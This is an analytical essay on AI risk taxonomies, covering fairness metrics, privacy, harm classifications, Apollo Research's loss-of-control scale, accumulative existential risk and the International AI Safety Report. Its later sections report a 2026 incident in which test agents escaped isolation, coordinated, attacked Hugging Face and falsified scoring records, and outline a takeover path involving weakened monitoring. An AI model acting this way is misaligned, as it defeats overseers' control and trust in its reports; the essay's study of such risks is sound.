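Suppose 100 people from group X and 100 from group Y apply for jobs. Fifty of the X applicants and 20 of the Y applicants are qualified. In both groups, a hiring model selects 80 per cent of qualified applicants and 10 per cent of unqualified ones.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified and selected | 5 | 8 |
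| Total selected out of 100 | 45 | 24 |

The model wrongly rejects 20 per cent of qualified people and wrongly accepts 10 per cent of unqualified people in each group, so it has **equal error rates**. But an applicant from X is almost twice as likely to get a job, so the model does not have **equal selection rates**.

The employer could equalise the selection rates by choosing 21 more people from Y. Only four qualified Y applicants remain, so at least 17 of the 21 would be unqualified. The employer would then accept 31 per cent of unqualified applicants from Y, compared with 10 per cent from X. It could instead select 21 fewer people from X. Even after dropping all five unqualified people, it would have to reject another 16 who were qualified. It would then reject more than half of X's qualified applicants, compared with a fifth of Y's.

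The conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. Let *q* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of qualified people selected, and *f* the share of unqualified people selected. The group's selection rate is *qt* + (1 − *q*)*f*. If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the selection rates differ by

(*q* of X − *q* of Y) × (*t* − *f*),

which here is (0.5 − 0.2) × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.21. The difference disappears only if the groups have equal shares of qualified people, or if the model selects unqualified people as often as qualified ones, which would make it useless.

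Equal error rates look like the better measure if the employer can trust its judgement of who is qualified. But if past managers underrated people from Y, the true number of qualified applicants may be well above 20, and the error rates in the table only appear equal. Unequal selection rates would at least give the employer a reason to investigate.

Equal selection rates can also hide discrimination. A model could select 45 people from each group but include 40 qualified people from X and only ten from Y. It would reject half of Y's qualified applicants, as in example B, and still pass the test. An auditor should therefore check both measures, and someone has to decide how much inequality in each is acceptable. Weidinger and colleagues note that it is unclear who should set such thresholds.

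### Privacy between ethics and security

Privacy harms fall into at least three of DeepMind's six risk areas. Leaking personal data is an information hazard, mass surveillance is a malicious use, and a chatbot drawing intimate details out of a trusting user is a human-computer interaction harm.

Even within information hazards, the same technical fault can lead to three kinds of harm. Lee Luda revealed people's addresses and bank details, which wronged those people and led to a class-action lawsuit. The coding assistant Copilot leaked working API keys, the codes that give a program access to an online service. This was a data-security failure that need not have exposed anyone's private life. Weidinger and colleagues also imagine a model that works out NASA's biggest security weakness by analysing many documents, which would be a national-security matter.

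A leak can fall into different categories depending on whose data it contains. If the patient in example A is a private citizen, the leak mainly wrongs her, but if she is a head of government, a foreign intelligence service may want the record and officials may treat the leak as a threat to the state. She loses her privacy in both cases, so classifying the leak only as a threat to the state could leave out her claim to an apology or compensation.

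The remedy also depends on whether the model leaked the information or inferred it. Developers can limit leaks of memorised data with differential privacy, a mathematical method that restricts how much anyone can learn about one individual from a dataset. It does not stop a model from guessing a user's religion or sexual orientation from patterns in other people's data. Preventing that may require banning certain inferences in particular products. Wrong guesses can also do harm, since an employer may discriminate against someone because of them.

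### Shelby and colleagues' five kinds of harm

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, sort harms by what happens to people instead of by how the model causes it. They define harms as "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's use in the world, and distinguish five kinds:

- Representational harms demean or stereotype a group, as when an image search for "CEO" shows almost only men.
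- Allocative harms deprive people of resources or opportunities, such as a loan or a job.
- Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works less well for some groups, for example a speech recogniser that misunderstands a dialect.
- Interpersonal harms affect relations between people, as when someone uses technology to stalk a former partner.
- Social-system harms affect society as a whole, for example by deepening economic inequality.

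Representational, allocative and quality-of-service harms fall within DeepMind's first area. Separating them helps diagnose example B. The rejected applicants suffer an allocative harm, but the cause might be a quality-of-service problem, such as software that misreads foreign qualifications. In that case, the employer could fix the software without changing how the model ranks people.

Example C is again difficult to place, because the immediate victim is a company and the scheme concerns people's experiences.

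The five kinds come from a review of 172 articles and frameworks. Shelby and colleagues coded every harm they found and grouped the codes into themes. About 80 per cent of the articles described more than one type. The method is good at collecting what researchers already discuss, but its results are weaker evidence that the five kinds are the natural divisions of the subject. The team included "allocative harm" and "representational harm" among its search terms because they already dominated the field, so their prominence in the results is unsurprising.

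### What developers and researchers miss

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* compares the risks that experts name with harms that have happened. The researchers collected about 461,000 model cards, documents that each describe an AI model, from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 14 per cent had a section on risks, and most of those sections were unfilled templates. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to extract the risks from the remaining sections. After removing duplicates, they had 2,863 risks.

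They then compared all 37,401 mentions of risk by developers, including repeated ones, with 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks and 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, which draws largely on news reports. Five of the seven categories gave these results:

| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
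| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Most of the developers' mentions were in the other two categories. Discrimination and toxicity made up 44 per cent of mentions and 27 per cent of incidents, while system failures and limitations made up 37 per cent of mentions and 24 per cent of incidents.

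The catalog concludes that developers and researchers overlook malicious use and misinformation. The evidence is strong for developers and malicious use, where the gap is more than fivefold. For researchers, the gap is much smaller (17 per cent against 22), and the percentages are shares of very different things, since a researcher may list a risk once while criminals may exploit it hundreds of times.

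The comparison is less useful for judging slow harms. Journalists can report a scam on the day it happens, but a gradual rise in inequality has no single date or culprit. The catalog's authors acknowledge that the low share of socioeconomic incidents therefore does not show that researchers worry too much about socioeconomic harms.

### "Ethical" and "societal" risks in the news

For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected 42,853 English-language news articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o extracted 47,731 negative impacts from the articles and assigned each to a category. "Societal risks" accounted for 31 per cent of the impacts and "ethical risks" for 2.3 per cent, less than the 3.5 per cent for existential risks.

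Journalists cover ethical issues more than the figure for "ethical risks" suggests, because Allaham and colleagues define that category narrowly, as unequal access to AI and problems of fairness, accountability and transparency in its development and use. They place privacy and discrimination under "legal and rights-related risks", which made up another 19 per cent. Their "societal risks" category is broader and includes unemployment, fraud, election interference, authoritarian uses of AI and damage to journalism.

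Two of the researchers classified a smaller sample of 1,060 impacts by hand, which allows an estimate of the definition's effect. In this sample, 28 impacts were ethical (2.6 per cent) and 299 were societal (28.2 per cent). Counting the 72 privacy and 37 discrimination impacts as ethical raises the ethical share to 12.9 per cent. This reduces the gap between the ethical and societal shares from about 26 percentage points to 15, so the narrow definition accounts for about 40 per cent of the original gap.

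Much of the remaining gap exists because the "societal" category is broad. It includes 100 cases of deception and manipulation, which one could reasonably call ethical risks, since deceiving people wrongs them. Moving these cases as well would reverse the order of the two categories, putting ethical risks at 22.4 per cent and societal risks at 18.8.

The figure of 2.3 per cent is also imprecise. When the researchers checked GPT-4o against their own labels, it found only 57 per cent of the impacts they had labelled ethical, and fewer than half of the impacts it labelled ethical matched their labels. They therefore left the category out of their detailed analysis. The published instructions to GPT-4o also define "existential threats" almost the same way as "ethical impact", apparently because of a copying error. GPT-4o still identified 95 per cent of the existential impacts, probably because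 the name was clear enough without the definition.

In a later study of six countries, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the same researchers replaced the categories with Slattery and colleagues' seven areas, none of which is called "ethical". The most common category was "socioeconomic and environmental" risks. A reader who saw only that heading could overestimate how often journalists cover environmental risks, which made up only about 1 per cent of impacts in the earlier study.

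### Is "ethical" a useful category?

One objection to a separate category of ethical harms is that every serious harm is an ethical matter. A terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon wrongs people far more gravely than an employer who uses a biased hiring model. The "ethical and social risks" in the title of DeepMind's paper include fraud, malware and code for weapons. If "ethical" covers all of these, it does little to separate one kind of risk from another.

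Defenders of the category can argue that it draws attention to wrongs that would not show up in a count of damage. In example B, the employer may fill every post with capable staff, there is no attacker or injury, and a safety engineer might find nothing to report. The rejected applicants still have a justified complaint, because they did not get a fair chance. A privacy violation can also wrong someone who loses no money and never learns of it.

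This is a good reason to include privacy and discrimination in a risk classification, but a weaker one for grouping them under the word "ethical". DeepMind's six areas and Shelby and colleagues' five kinds of harm cover these wrongs without that heading. More specific headings also make it clearer what an auditor should test. Under "discrimination", the auditor would compare selection and error rates between groups, and under "privacy", check whether the model reveals personal data. Under "ethical", the auditor would have to decide what to look for.

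## Loss of control: Apollo Research's scale and the charge of speculation

DeepMind's researchers left superintelligence out of their taxonomy in 2021 because it lay too far beyond existing systems. Loss of control has since become a separate category in European rules, a California law and several AI companies' safety policies, but its scope differs among these documents.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, tried to settle what counts as loss of control in a November report. They worry that if officials apply the term to every case of a chatbot disobeying instructions, people may come to dismiss the whole danger as speculative. They also worry that officials may miss the early signs if nobody knows what would count.

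### How definitions differ

Definitions of loss of control differ on how capable the AI has to be. Some writers use the term only for superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires just a "sufficiently capable machine". Definitions also differ on whether people lose control or oversight, and it is possible to lose one without the other. A hospital might see everything an agent does and be unable to stop it, or be able to stop it but not notice that it should.

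Definitions also differ on whether a loss of control must be hard to reverse. The *International AI Safety Report* requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers only to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, the European wording covers the July 2025 incident in which an agent deleted a company's live database, because the agent ignored an instruction. The report's definition does not cover it, because the user easily regained control.

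Stix and colleagues looked at how older industries use the term and found even less agreement. Loss of control can mean an aircraft leaving its intended flight path in aviation, a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source in the nuclear industry, and unauthorised access to personal data in cybersecurity. The hospital chatbot's disclosure of a patient's record (example A) would therefore count as a loss of control in the cybersecurity sense, even though the hospital could switch the chatbot off at any time.

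### Deviation, bounded and strict loss of control

Since the definitions did not settle the question, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works for loss-of-control scenarios. They found 40 that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions, but only 12 were detailed enough to estimate the economic damage. Four of these 12 end in human extinction. The other eight are two pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure, a war, a cyber incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation.

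They placed the 12 scenarios on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop both the AI system and the harmful process it has started. If an agent contaminates a city's water supply, for example, engineers may shut down the agent within minutes but need weeks to clean the pipes. The result is a scale with three degrees:

| Degree | Description | Economic damage | Example |
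|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm, easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion | An agent deletes a company's database |
| Bounded loss of control | Great harm, difficult but possible to contain | Above $1.4 billion, short of an existential catastrophe | An AI system locks staff out of critical infrastructure |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent harm to humanity as a whole | About $550 trillion | Human extinction |

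Stix and colleagues count only the bounded and strict degrees as loss of control, which puts the line between everyday failures and loss of control at $1.4 billion in losses. They reached this figure by adjusting a $1 billion threshold for inflation. The threshold comes from a 2011 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security, which treats a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it causes at least that much in losses.

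Because the damage varies so widely, the axes are logarithmic. An event's score is

100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion).

The $1.4 billion line therefore lies at 62 out of 100. The least costly of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores 71.

In the scenario "CyberChain Reaction", an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and operations at hospitals and ports slow severely. People take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. Stix and colleagues class this as bounded because people eventually regain control. If the damage came to $50 billion, the scenario would score 73 on the scale. If the administrators had instead regained access within an hour, at a cost of $1 million, the score would be 41, and the same behaviour by the same system would be classed as a deviation. If nobody ever regained control and humanity died out, the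 score would be 100.

The graph plots severity against persistence, but Stix and colleagues used the same damage estimate for both, so every scenario lies on the diagonal. They acknowledge that cost is an imperfect proxy. It works badly for an AI system that copies itself onto thousands of computers, resists every attempt to remove it and does little damage. People would clearly have lost control of such a system, but the scale would classify it as a deviation because of its low cost.

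A scenario can also be costly without involving a loss of control. If thousands of employers used the biased hiring model (example B), rejected applicants could lose more than $1.4 billion in wages, yet any employer could stop using the model at any time. Stix and colleagues avoid misclassifying such cases by checking each scenario against existing definitions before estimating its cost. Anyone who uses the $1.4 billion threshold without that check could easily misapply it.

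The evidence for the line is thin. Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control" excludes today's failures because none of the 12 scenarios falls below it. But they had selected works that discuss the implications of future AI progress, which are unlikely to focus on failures like deleted databases. No scenario falls below $30 billion, so the evidence would fit a line at $10 billion equally well. The Homeland Security assessment also has a lower threshold, $100 million, for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. An AI-caused blackout that cost $500 million would be a national event by that standard but only a deviation on Apollo's scale. Stix and colleagues do say that their boundaries are not exact, and the three degrees are useful even without the dollar figure.

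### Sudden or gradual, decisive or accumulative

Apollo's scale measures how severe an outcome is, regardless of how it came about. Stix and colleagues warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which nobody can identify the moment control was lost. But they leave the slow disempowerment of humanity out of their scale because it is too uncertain.

Chin includes both gradual and sudden loss of control. The case for a sudden takeover rests on two ideas. The orthogonality thesis is that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, including a harmful one. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different goals lead to similar intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, because these steps help with almost any goal. Chin observes that the arguments seldom describe the physical steps that would lead to a catastrophe. The pathway Chin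 maps, in which an AI makes biological weapons and drones, comes from a work of fiction.

Chin compares a sudden takeover to the Chilean coup of 1973, in which the armed forces overthrew an elected government that could do little to stop them. The parallel for gradual loss of control is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when interacting trading programs helped to erase almost $1 trillion from US share prices. The coup shows that a well-placed and coordinated group can seize power quickly, but it is not evidence about whether an AI system could. The crash is an awkward example of gradual loss because prices rebounded within half an hour. It does support the narrower point that traders had spent years handing decisions to software before the danger became visible.

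*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risk. On the decisive hypothesis, superintelligent AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that destroys humanity or its prospects. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh calls the decisive view "conventional", citing Nick Bostrom's work on superintelligence and the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". The word describes what specialists in existential risk usually assume. An insurer or a factory inspector would find the same scenario unconventional, because their methods depend on records of past accidents. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that a growing number of scholars do not hold the decisive view. Chin, who treats sudden and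 gradual loss of control equally, is a later example.

To illustrate the accumulative hypothesis, Kasirzadeh imagines the year 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Household devices are easy to hack, governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hampers every attempt to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

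An obvious objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and gives the spread and economic effects of COVID-19 as an example. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can travel, but most economies recovered, so it is poor evidence for the argument's most important step, from a severe crisis to a permanent one.

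Kasirzadeh also answers the objection that so many interacting causes are impossible to track. She argues that the complexity is realistic and gives regulators a reason to monitor for early warnings. However, regulators need to know what level of disruption is dangerous, and she leaves setting those thresholds to later work. Until someone sets them, almost any bad news about AI could count as support for the hypothesis.

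Chin treats "gradual" and "accumulative" as the same thing, but they differ in two ways. A gradual loss of control can leave people comfortable but powerless without any collapse, whereas Kasirzadeh's accumulative path ends in one. In her scenario, people also cause much of the damage by using AI for fraud, surveillance and war. Criminals and governments could cause the collapse with AI systems that obeyed every instruction, so an accumulative catastrophe is an AI risk but doesn't always involve losing control of AI.

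Kasirzadeh recommends central controls modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation regime to prevent a decisive catastrophe. For accumulative risks, she prefers a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators do.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating several of its models on a set of hacking exercises, some of the AI agents got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Example C is based on this event. The fullest outside account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three investigators, two from METR (an independent evaluator of AI systems) and one from Redwood Research (a safety research group), spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of what agents had done and written.

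They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had been exchanging messages. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Because of a flaw in the test, many had received impossible exercises and started looking for ways to cheat. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had reported that the agents were trying to steal solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it.

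The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. Some risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the others. In about 7 per cent of the records METR evaluated, agents had made false entries to mislead the scoring system, all on a small scale.

METR's figures for the number of agents are based on more than 70,000 messages and files. Its conclusions about motives are less certain, because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The investigation covered only 7 to 13 July and excluded a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report, although METR states that it disclosed any other important removals there.

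#### Cyberattack, malfunction or loss of control?

Hugging Face first treated the event as a cyberattack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive then said there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

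The OECD's incident monitor has used several labels for the Hugging Face incident. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the cyberattack to a malfunction and also describes a failure of control. A week later, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) refers to "malfunction or misuse". An AI system wrote these explanations and the OECD does not endorse them, but a careful human might also have had trouble choosing a single label.

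"Cyberattack" describes what happened to Hugging Face, whose security staff had the same work to do whoever was behind the intrusion, but it does not explain why the attack took place. "Misuse" fits badly because nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack. "Malfunction" fits if it means any behaviour that developers did not intend, but the word suggests a broken part, and the agents hacked effectively.

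The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) uses Perrow's term for a disaster caused by small, interacting failures. METR's findings partly support this reading. The impossible exercises and the incomplete isolation were each minor flaws but became dangerous together.

Whether the attack was a loss of control depends on the definition. It meets the literal European wording, because OpenAI could not reliably direct the agents. The *International AI Safety Report* also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, and the attack does not meet that condition because it ended within days. But METR does not know why many of the agents stopped when they did, so the ending is only weak evidence that OpenAI could have halted them at will.

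On Apollo's scale, the break-in would be a deviation unless it cost more than $1.4 billion, and neither OECD entry suggests damage near that amount. The scale is least helpful in cases like this. Stix and colleagues describe some deviations as possible "canaries in the coal mine", but the scale puts such warnings in the same category as an unwanted online purchase.

The choice of label has practical effects. Two members of the US Congress cited the break-in when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require developers to report loss-of-control events, but only those that occur outside "structured testing", as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out. OpenAI's agents were being tested, so the bill apparently would not have required a report of the break-in.

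#### A warning, or bad engineering?

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, considers the break-in far more serious than earlier cases of AI systems cheating on tests. Writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) says that, compared with the cheating known six months before, it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. In the takeover Cotra describes, agents would set up a hidden operation on the AI company's own computers, draw in newer models and weaken the monitoring, while staff handed over more and more of their work. Cotra expects that agents will probably be able to take the first step within six months.

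The 50 per cent figure is an uncalculated impression, and most of the steps have not happened. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to deceive an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Cotra does not find this reassuring, because agents that did hide from people might not give such a clear warning.

Others object to portraying AI models as rogue machines. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues that basic engineering would have prevented the incident (interview summarised in AI Now Institute, *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*). In her view, talk of autonomous models lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, adds that words such as "thinking" and "wanting" bring in assumptions about sentience. Timnit Gebru, a researcher who has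 long criticised AI companies, described OpenAI's announcement as "a masterclass in branding and marketing" (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*).

Khlaaf is right that OpenAI's precautions failed, and METR's evidence of poor isolation supports her. But weak isolation explains only how the agents were able to attack, not why hundreds of them did so after writing that it was outside their task. Describing that behaviour accurately does not require any view on sentience. OpenAI can be responsible for the incident and also have lost control of its agents.

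### Why loss of control has counted as speculative

No AI takeover has occurred, nor has any other event that Stix and colleagues would call a loss of control, so nobody can estimate the likelihood of one from past cases, as insurers do with house fires. The record of smaller failures is growing. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. Calculating a rate from such a log would also require knowing how many agents ran without incident. Even a precise rate of small escapes would not show how likely one of them is to become a catastrophe.

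Another reason to call the argument speculative is that it depends on capabilities AI systems did not have when people first made it. This reason is much weaker now that METR has found agents that coordinated in their hundreds, broke into another company and falsified records of their own actions. But no known system has kept itself running against determined human opposition for months, or obtained its own supply of computers and power. Researchers also disagree about which abilities a system would need to escape human control.

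Stix and colleagues respond by focusing on decisions people can already make about where an AI system is used, which tools it can reach and what it may do. A hospital chatbot that can open only the current patient's file cannot copy the whole archive, however clever it is. The hospital can impose this limit without taking a view on superintelligence.

The harm also has no obvious upper bound. Apollo's scale stops at $550 trillion, but anyone who counts the lives of future generations would put the loss from extinction much higher. Even with the cap, small disagreements about probability matter more than anything else in the estimate. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $550 trillion is an expected loss of $550 billion, and a one-in-a-million chance is an expected loss of $550 million. The first is almost 400 times Apollo's threshold for a national event and the second is below it, and no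 data exist to choose between the two probabilities.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that the precautionary principle, under which people assess a danger before they take it on, applies when the possible harm is extreme and its likelihood is unknown. They recommend developing AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. The principle, like the "bottom-line thinking" of Chinese writers, could apply to almost any technology, so they need some reason to think this catastrophe is more likely than most. They find it partly in theory and partly in surveys of researchers' opinions. The problem of unbounded harm remains as serious as before, and more incidents will not remove it.

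Loss of control is unusual because the danger comes from the AI system itself. Security specialists look for an attacker, and safety engineers look for a part that breaks, but Bengio and colleagues describe a system that can be dangerous without either. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a model learns a goal that produces good behaviour in training and testing but different behaviour once deployed. Suppose a hospital trains an agent to shorten its waiting list. The agent might pass every test by scheduling patients efficiently, then start deleting their names in real use.

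This part of the argument, once the strangest, is now the best supported. The break-in at Hugging Face is direct evidence that agents can start a harmful operation no one asked for. The false entries show that investigators cannot always trust the records an agent leaves. Whether such behaviour could grow into something permanent is still speculative.

### Bottlenecks and resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) express a more moderate scepticism in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They consider AI transformative and want better evidence on whether it will speed up its own development. But they expect people and organisations, which change slowly, to limit how fast AI transforms society. They regard alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as only one defence among several, and they consider resilience the most neglected.

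A hospital that can work from paper for a week is resilient in this sense. If an AI system locked the hospital's staff out, as in "CyberChain Reaction", patients would still receive treatment. The precaution works equally well against a criminal, a software fault or a rogue agent, so the hospital can prepare without settling how likely each one is.

Two of the three, Narayanan and Kapoor, had taken a stronger position in *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that described AI as a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply, predicted that within two to ten years AI would begin to improve itself in a loop, and that the resulting systems would make any list of things AI cannot do irrelevant.

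The two sides disagree mainly about whether a very capable system would still have to wait for slow human institutions. Hospitals and courts adopt new technology slowly, which supports Kapoor and colleagues' argument for most of the economy. Their argument is weakest inside AI companies, which adopt their own systems first and fastest. Cotra's route to a takeover starts there, and so did the attack on Hugging Face. Slow adoption also gives little protection against an accumulative catastrophe, which could build up at any pace of adoption, although a slower pace would leave more time to notice it.

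### Does the category distract from present harms?

Some critics accept that loss of control is possible but argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from people AI already harms, such as the applicants in example B. Kasirzadeh attributes part of this dispute to a belief that the two kinds of risk are separate. She cites a 2023 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that his worries were "different" from Gebru's and that hers were not "existentially serious".

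Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw different accounts of AI's risks, including apocalyptic ones. Those who saw the apocalyptic accounts remained highly concerned about current problems, and participants generally worried more about bias, misinformation and job losses than about a catastrophe. Hoes concluded in a University of Zurich statement that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

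*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats this result as refuting the distraction argument. It comes close to doing so for public opinion, because the experiments were large and tested for the effect that critics had predicted.

But the critics are also concerned with what governments and companies do. Although people can worry about two things at once, an inspector who spends a day testing for dangerous capabilities cannot spend it checking hiring software. The experiments did not measure budgets, staff or parliamentary time. Comparing spending before and after governments took up existential risk would test this part of the argument better.

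Warnings of extinction may be a poor way to win support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk mobilised them least in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children mobilised them most. These results don't show how likely a catastrophe is, but they suggest that campaigners against loss of control have little to gain from talking only about extinction.

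Kasirzadeh answers that the competition is partly an illusion. If present harms can accumulate into a catastrophe, then reducing fraud, surveillance and unemployment also reduces existential risk. That may be true of harms that weaken whole institutions. But a fairer hiring model would not have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face, and a regulator with a fixed budget would still have to decide how much to spend on each kind of risk.

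## Sorting by cause: the International AI Safety Report

A regulator dividing a budget between kinds of risk needs to know who could prevent each one, and sorting risks by cause can help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has three categories of cause. In malicious use, a person deliberately causes harm with an AI system. In a malfunction, the system fails or behaves in an unexpected and harmful way. Systemic risks come from the wide use of AI across society and the economy. (EU law uses "systemic risk" in a different sense.)

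The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the report. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. According to Bengio's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of the advisory panel. The United States had a member on the panel for the first edition but is not among the 29.

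Panel members comment on drafts, but the writers decide on the content. The writers do not recommend policies, and they disagree with one another. They include Charlotte Stix, who worked on Apollo Research's scale for loss of control, and Sayash Kapoor, who expects slow-moving institutions to limit the effects of AI.

### Eight risks and the evidence for them

The February 2026 edition has eight entries. The quotations in the table are the writers' own words about the evidence.

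| Category | Entry | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | AI-generated content and criminal activity | Harms are "well-documented", but data on how common and severe they are remain limited |
| Malicious use | Influence and manipulation | Real-world use is "documented but not yet widespread" |
| Malicious use | Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups are "actively using" AI, but whether it helps attackers or defenders more "remains uncertain" |
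| Malicious use | Biological and chemical risks | Developers "could not exclude the possibility" that their models would help novices make weapons |
| Malfunctions | Reliability challenges | Failures have already caused harm, and current techniques reduce them "but not to the level required" in many high-stakes settings |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks", and experts disagree about the future |
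| Systemic risks | Labour market impacts | There is "no effect on overall employment" so far, but "some signs" of lower demand for early-career workers in some occupations |
| Systemic risks | Risks to human autonomy | "Early evidence suggests" that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking |

The strength of the evidence can vary widely between risks in the same category. Malicious use includes voice-cloning fraud, which has many known victims, and biological weapons, where the evidence comes mostly from tests. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Someone trying to make a weapon would still need equipment, regulated materials and practical skill.

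The evidence on manipulation also differs inside and outside the laboratory. In one experiment, talking to an AI system shifted people's beliefs about the answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 points for talking to a person. On social media, however, only about 1 per cent of the content flagged as misleading is classified as AI-generated. That figure is reassuring about public propaganda, but it excludes private conversations with chatbots, which nobody flags.

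Findings on systemic risks vary with the setting studied. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment. But on one online job platform, writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2 per cent within four months of ChatGPT's release. After three months of working with AI support, clinicians were about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours without it.

The International AI Safety Report draws on evidence published before December 2025, and some of its judgements are now out of date. It reports no known case of a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real cyberattack from start to finish by itself. In the summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*. The report's judgement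 that current systems cannot pose a loss-of-control risk was also made before these incidents.

### Loss of control as a malfunction

The report classifies loss of control as a malfunction, so an AI system that permanently escapes human control falls in the same category as a chatbot that invents a court case for a lawyer's brief.

In both cases, the system does something its developers and users did not intend. The International AI Safety Report defines reliability as the extent to which a system functions as intended. It traces most loss-of-control scenarios to misalignment, a system's tendency to behave in ways that conflict with people's intentions. In one experiment on goal misgeneralisation, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

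But an invented court case usually shows a lack of ability, whereas an escape would require a system capable enough to evade monitoring, carry out long plans and resist attempts to shut it down. The system would also need a tendency to use these abilities harmfully, and people would have to deploy it with enough access to do damage. Chin's "competency" dimension would separate the two cases.

Technical progress can also reduce one of the two risks while increasing the other. As models have improved, they have generally become less likely to invent facts, but early evidence suggests that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit flaws in the feedback used to train them. A developer could therefore report fewer malfunctions each year while the most dangerous kind became more likely.

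*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a 2025 response to the first edition, objects that reliability and safety are related but not the same. For example, a model that reliably follows instructions is unsafe if it gives a poisoner accurate advice.

Loss of control is an awkward subdivision of malfunctions because it can result from any of the report's three causes. The 2026 entry concentrates on "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control. In the "passive" kind, which resembles Chin's gradual loss of control, people come to rely too heavily on AI for decisions. Similar scenarios appear under human autonomy, which is a systemic risk. The report also notes that someone might deliberately design or instruct an AI system to escape, from malice or from a belief that AI should be free. Doing so from malice would fit the definition of malicious use.

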